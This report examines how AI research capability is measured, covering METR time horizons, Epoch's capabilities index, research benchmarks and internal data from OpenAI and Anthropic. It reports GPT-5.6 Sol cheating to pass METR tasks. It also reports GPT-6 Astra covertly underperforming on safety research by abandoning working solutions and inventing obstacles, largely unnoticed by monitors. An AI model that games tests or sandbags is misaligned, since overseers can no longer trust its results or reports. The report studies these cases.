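The table's figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart. The rest are METR's January 2026 estimates, which include 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
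| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| o3 | 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's estimates for individual models change when it changes its tasks. It first put GPT-5 at 2.3 hours, then raised that by 55% when it expanded the set to 228 tasks. By April 2026, after METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting, Lee put it at 3 hours.

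The rate of growth is steadier than the horizons themselves, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon together and so distorts the growth between them less. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. At these three rates, horizons grow by factors of about 3.4, 7 and 17 a year.

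*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data can't rule out.

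A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly rose as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of GPT-4 and o1 are at opposite ends of that 2-to-30-minute range, so the tenfold gap between them probably exaggerates how much better o1 was. The later increase from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 is beyond that range.

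### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by spring 2026 it had too few. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

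In June, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating to get passing scores on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest is the most relevant for research, because people cannot rely on a result obtained by cheating.

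Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues responded in November with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker where success was harder to define.

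### What a 12-hour horizon leaves out

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take skilled people roughly 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them about 70 minutes. Whether that gap is surprising depends on why models fail.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) examines the simplest account, in which a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h, the half-life, is its 50% horizon. The model's 80% horizon is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours, more than three times the figure METR found.

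The next table compares this account with the logistic curve that passes through METR's two points.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6 failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and the curve suggests it would complete more very long ones. Length is therefore a fairly weak guide to whether it will succeed, and something else about the task must matter a great deal. METR saw this directly with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

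A long task differs from a chain of short ones. A model with an independent 80% chance of completing each 70-minute task would complete all ten in a chain, nearly 12 hours of work, only 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 50% of the time on single tasks that long, presumably because it could notice and repair its mistakes along the way, or because those tasks happened to suit it.

The shorter horizon is safer to plan around when giving research to a model, unless a failure would be easy to detect. Running the model again helps only with tasks it sometimes completes.

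The tenfold gap may be partly due to chance, since the 12-hour figure could be as low as 5 hours. The gap was four- to sixfold for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, and about fourfold for Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 4 hours at 80%.

### Disputes over the measure

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care METR took over its tasks but object to using human time to measure difficulty at all. One task, writing software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification and took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Careful work on that many special cases is hard in a different way from a day spent looking for a new idea. Ord finds the measure useful but notes that models struggle with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and quickly do some jobs that would take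 people an extremely long time.

Within METR's own tasks, however, the time a task takes people predicts model success well. The average success rate across models fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 83% of the variation. The objection is stronger when someone applies a time horizon measured on software tasks to another kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

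After the Claude Mythos Preview result, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, because the main weakness of these models is unreliability. He would prefer figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, and that the result would be very sensitive to a few faulty ones. The professionals METR hired didn't meet that standard either, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the longer tasks. A model at its 50% horizon therefore succeeds about as often as those people did overall, although a person may be more likely to know when an attempt has failed.

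Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools, such as software for running and checking code, and less from larger models. METR tests a model together with its tools, so the chart doesn't show how much each contributed. The chart supports the forecast that later products will be more capable, but it is weak evidence that scaling is the reason.

The tasks are also tidier than most research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they need no cooperation with anyone, rarely involve a scarce resource and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate, so messiness may delay progress without stopping it. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole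 piece of work than when a program tests it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, far below what the METR chart would suggest for its newest models.

### The capabilities index

Because METR's tasks had become too easy, some analysts turned to Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) to extend the trend. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assigns each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is σ(a(C − D)), so a model whose ability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The method fits all these values to the known scores at once.

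A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, since the older would fail the new tests and the newer would get full marks on the old ones. They can still go on the same scale because models released in between took both kinds of test.

Jaeho Lee reported for Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. These scores include no human comparison, so 166 could be above or below the level of a working scientist.

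Analysts convert the index into human time by comparing it with METR's horizons. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five-point increase in the index. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra, which scores four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, would have a horizon about 1.7 times as long. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours.

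That estimate is longer than nearly all of the 228 tasks behind the horizons in the table above, so those horizons can't confirm it. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks go into the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering, a gap that changes the estimated horizon by a factor of 2.3. Software engineering is the better match for METR's tasks. The rule is reasonable for ranking new models, but it gives only a rough idea of how many hours of work they can do.

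A high index score also doesn't guarantee good work in a particular job. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, including the top two on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Experiments and replications

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, more closely resembles a researcher's daily work. It contains seven problems in machine learning engineering, such as speeding up code for a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model. The goal and scoring method are fixed in advance, so the test covers designing and running experiments but not choosing the research question.

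In the first results, whether people or AI agents scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents worked fast but soon stopped making progress, while the experts kept learning from their experiments.

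OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether a model can replicate published research. The model receives one of 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference and has to write the code and reproduce the results without seeing the original code. A marking scheme with more than 8,000 items across the 20 papers gives credit for partial success. The best agent at the time, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for o1. The benchmark tests reading, implementation and experiment, but not the ability to come up with a research idea, since each paper provides one that has already been shown to work.

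Models have improved a lot on tasks as long as RE-Bench's. METR includes the seven problems in its time-horizon set and counts an attempt as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. On the logistic curve above, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed at 56% of eight-hour tasks. An early-2026 model can therefore do roughly what a specialist does in a full day on problems with a clear score. But in July 2026 METR still thought that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

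### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) therefore defined a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. Suppose an agent improves a program by 1% for $500 and then finds nothing more, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The agent makes more progress on any budget below $2,500, so its expenditure horizon is $2,500.

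Running the agent a second time wouldn't necessarily give another 1%. METR explains that an agent that can make only some kinds of improvement will quickly use those up, leaving none for a second run.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Since May 2024, contributors had reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. The problem is small, but some of the results matter elsewhere, such as the training method Muon, which started in the speedrun and has since spread widely. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, that work costs $2,400.

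Six models then worked alone on a version that people had already optimised heavily, each spending up to about $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when the timing was repeated. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

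At the human cost per improvement, $10,000 would cut training time by about 4%. Halving it would take 69 successive improvements of 1%, or about $170,000 of labour, so the agents made a real but small contribution. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could go into the project, though many weren't very original.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This and the seemingly opposite speedrun result can both be right, because the tasks differ. A competent specialist can complete METR's time-horizon tasks, whereas the speedrun requires an improvement that dozens of earlier contributors had missed. Agents are very cheap for the first kind of work but were still poor value for much of the second.

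METR's estimate of the human cost could be very inaccurate. It comes from the two interviews and a language model's estimates of the effort behind recent contributions, which gave a similar figure. METR's setup also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, although METR thinks a more efficient setup would hardly raise the largest gain. More importantly, the agents worked without people. A researcher who chose the promising ideas and left the agent to test them might do better than either alone. The experiment also came before GPT-6 Astra, and its results could go out of date quickly, judging by the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

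### Inventing methods

Finding a new method is closer to what most people mean by research, and under favourable conditions AI agents have done it better than specialists. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. Alignment research is work on making models behave as their developers intend. The agents had to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattering the user, in small, openly available models. They reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

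The human standard is high, and the agents had to come up with approaches as well as carry them out. But people had already identified the faults and found ways to measure them. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts help most when an agent has a reliable score, since it can try one method after another and keep the best. The study is strong evidence that AI can replace specialists in the search for methods. It doesn't test whether an agent would have noticed the faults in the first place, or whether the same methods would work on the largest models.

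METR's November tests did not give models a ready-made score to improve. The models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which meant deciding what was worth measuring and how. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge which research ideas deserve months of work. The model chooses the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and its score is the share of choices that match experts' labels. The best model scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%.

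With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. The best model's result is at the edge of that range, and 77% is far above it.

In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun with three newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than chance, and the other two scored close to chance. The results show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same generation of models made in mathematics and programming. They also don't show that newer models have become worse judges, because a score somewhat below 50% could be luck.

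The labels are experts' opinions about which proposal is better, not records of which one succeeded. A model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally be right, but confirming that would require carrying out both projects.

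## How AI is used for research inside AI companies

AI companies now use models for parts of their own unfinished research. Nobody chose this work for being easy to score, so in that respect the companies' records are a better test than a benchmark. But the companies sell the models, collect most of the data and decide what to publish. OpenAI has released the most figures. Anthropic let outsiders examine its data, then removed most of the best evidence from the outsiders' public report.

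### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its first success rates for coding agents on tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, whereas most of METR's task times are measured. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and left points off one graph if they came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counted managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers.

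In an update on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that between March and October the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The rates varied greatly with the type of work. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's summary.

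| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did best at watching and explaining, and worst at writing new code that had to fit into a large existing system.

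OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Based on the table, if researchers switched a fifth of their requests from serving code to monitoring, the overall success rate would rise by roughly 11 points even if the model stayed the same. They would have to switch more than 40% of their requests to produce the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, so better agents probably account for a good part of it. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an assistant.

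### Minutes at work, hours on tests

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google had published a chart like OpenAI's with its Gemini Argon model. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Forecasters who convert scores on the capabilities index into time horizons get roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's figures. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do in real research.

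The conversion explains some of this gap, but much of it remains unexplained. The longest 80% horizon that METR has measured directly and considers reliable is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, rather than 33 times.

The required success rate matters most when comparing Naam's minutes with headlines about horizons of many hours, which usually refer to 50% success. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with two-to-four-hour tasks treated as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, gives the same agents a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% success and about 16 minutes at 80%. METR's own tests have produced similar gaps. It first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting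 nearly five hours*.

Applied to OpenAI's March figures, the calculation gives horizons of 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's long-run estimate of 131 days, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast from METR's chart. But the calculation extends a curve to tasks far shorter than any used to fit it. If agents had completed 12% of the long March tasks instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would be 17 minutes, and the small improvement since then would disappear.

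The human times may also be for people with different knowledge of the code. METR times skilled newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some of METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who already know the code, 16 minutes of their work could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. That range includes the 4 hours METR measured, so this difference alone might explain the remaining gap. OpenAI's description of its method refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying whether that person knows the code.

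Naam accepts that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, but thinks the gap is too large for this to fully explain. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, but a researcher's requests are often vague or depend on things the agent was never told. This is the strongest part of his argument, and METR's finding that models do worse on messy tasks supports it.

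His figures are less damaging to the claim that agents are useful. Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks and an agent completes 46% of them. That saves about 14 hours of work, or almost 9 after subtracting half an hour to check each attempt. If each check takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time. So an agent that is well below 80% reliable can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot, but they often aren't. OpenAI found that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

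Naam also acknowledges that steady doubling would soon close even a large gap. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's long-run rate. He and the forecasters he criticises therefore disagree mainly about whether reliability on real work will improve as fast as benchmark performance, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to settle that.

### When a model holds back

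A model can score poorly on research tasks it is able to do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

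The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company could not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

Data from real use could therefore understate GPT-6 Astra's ability by more than a third on work like this. The effect can't explain most of the low rates in the table, since code for serving models to customers is not safety research. It also makes the model a worse research assistant, whatever its ability, because a scientist who gets a poor result needs to know whether the idea failed or the assistant didn't try. This matters more as safety work expands, and the working time that OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from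 January to September.

### The research intern and the source of ideas

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in its September post that it had met the goal, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

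The definition sets no success rate and allows a person to steer. OpenAI's own data show that over the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents failed to complete about two-thirds of such tasks on their own, so they are unlikely to be reliable on unsupervised work lasting days. OpenAI can reasonably use the word "intern" if it means an assistant who needs supervision and frequent correction. It would be a mistake to read the announcement as a claim that models had matched a specialist working alone.

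OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use grew at every stage between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Much of the growth was in technical help and in monitoring runs. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

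For the November update, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the pretraining researchers said that people came up with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra and that models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

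These recollections come from a small group, and people may remember their own contributions better than a program's. But the group is the best placed to know, and its recollections fit the poor results models get when judging research proposals. Staff told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

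The same researchers value the agents highly as assistants. Of 28 asked, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. This is one of the few direct comparisons with a named kind of specialist, although it is hypothetical and the sample is small. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. These preferences don't show that the agents could replace a human colleague, because a researcher can value ten fast assistants more than one colleague even if none of them could do that colleague's job.

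### From faster tasks to faster research

Agent use has grown much faster than agents' success rates. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. One researcher in ten used $23,000 or more. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown, and running more experiments doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that agents do worst to become the bottleneck. For example, if agents did 55% of the work behind a new model 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

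People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but AI is very unlikely to have sped them up.

In February, METR (2026) published an update with late-2025 models. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. However, some developers were unwilling to work without AI, so they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. METR thinks these people and tasks may have had much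 more to gain from AI. It concluded that recent models probably do speed up developers, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

The trial covers software development with models that are now old, so its figures are of little use for judging GPT-6 at OpenAI, but it is still a good reason to discount self-reports, including those from AI companies' staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno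 a la IA* (2026) reports. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Code counts are more objective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Equal conciseness is a big assumption, because language models can easily write longer code than a person would.

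### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company-wide measure avoids some of these problems because it is based on the models that the research produces. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

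Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

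Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased internal models.

The index consists mostly of well-defined tasks with easily checked answers, so a doubling there doesn't mean models are improving twice as fast at choosing questions or conversing. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but it also says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

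METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If growth was 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the extra 0.9 would be about 0.7, so Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the added help from AI. METR thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few important contributions on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

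OpenAI's figures show a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version than on the original. OpenAI and Anthropic use different indexes and starting dates, so Anthropic may not have accelerated more. Still, heavy use of agents at OpenAI has not obviously doubled the rate of improvement on this measure, even though the company's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before.

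### More spending as another cause

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments should make faster progress even if its researchers never use a coding agent.

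METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Imas and Garicano could still be right, because spending on salaries, data and computing power for experiments can grow faster while the compute for final training runs grows at its old rate. The two explanations also overlap, because some of the extra spending pays for the AI agents that Anthropic's researchers use.

Naam adds that Anthropic was behind its rivals, and a company can improve unusually quickly while it catches up with methods its rivals already have. METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included, which is consistent with this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

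Neither explanation supports the claim that larger training runs caused the recent speed-up. METR looked for a surge in compute that could explain it and did not find one. Training compute did keep growing at Anthropic, so scale may still account for much of the underlying rate of progress. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

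### The evidence outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR gave it a full version of about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which a reader would need to judge whether AI or spending was the cause. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret even the full data.

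Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, since Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration was awkward for the company. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed a report that its models were improving twice as fast.

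The exact figure matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the full report. The threshold of 2 is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the published measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

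What a company leaves out can change how much AI appears to speed up its research. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. After comparing the two versions, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

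## New results in mathematics and science

Outsiders had to take much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal data on trust, but anyone can check a published proof. A model also can't have memorised a result that nobody had found. However, companies choose which discoveries to announce.

### From school arithmetic to FrontierMath

In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of arithmetic word problems, and children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. By 2025, models were making small contributions to research. *GPT-5 for AI-assisted discovery* mentions a key step in a proof by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a counterexample that the mathematician Terence Tao found using ChatGPT.

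Epoch AI's FrontierMath covers the generations since then. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of problems written by professional mathematicians that can take a specialist days or weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The first and last scores in the table come from 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and GPT-5 Pro's comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

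| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 97.6% |

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier models may have lost marks for right answers, so part of the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 probably comes from the correction. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra is more reliable because both took the corrected test. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, while GPT-5.5 solved about 31, based on the score in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

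OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped its models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* similarly reports 25% and 55%. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Measuring further progress requires problems that people haven't solved either.

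### Ten long-open problems

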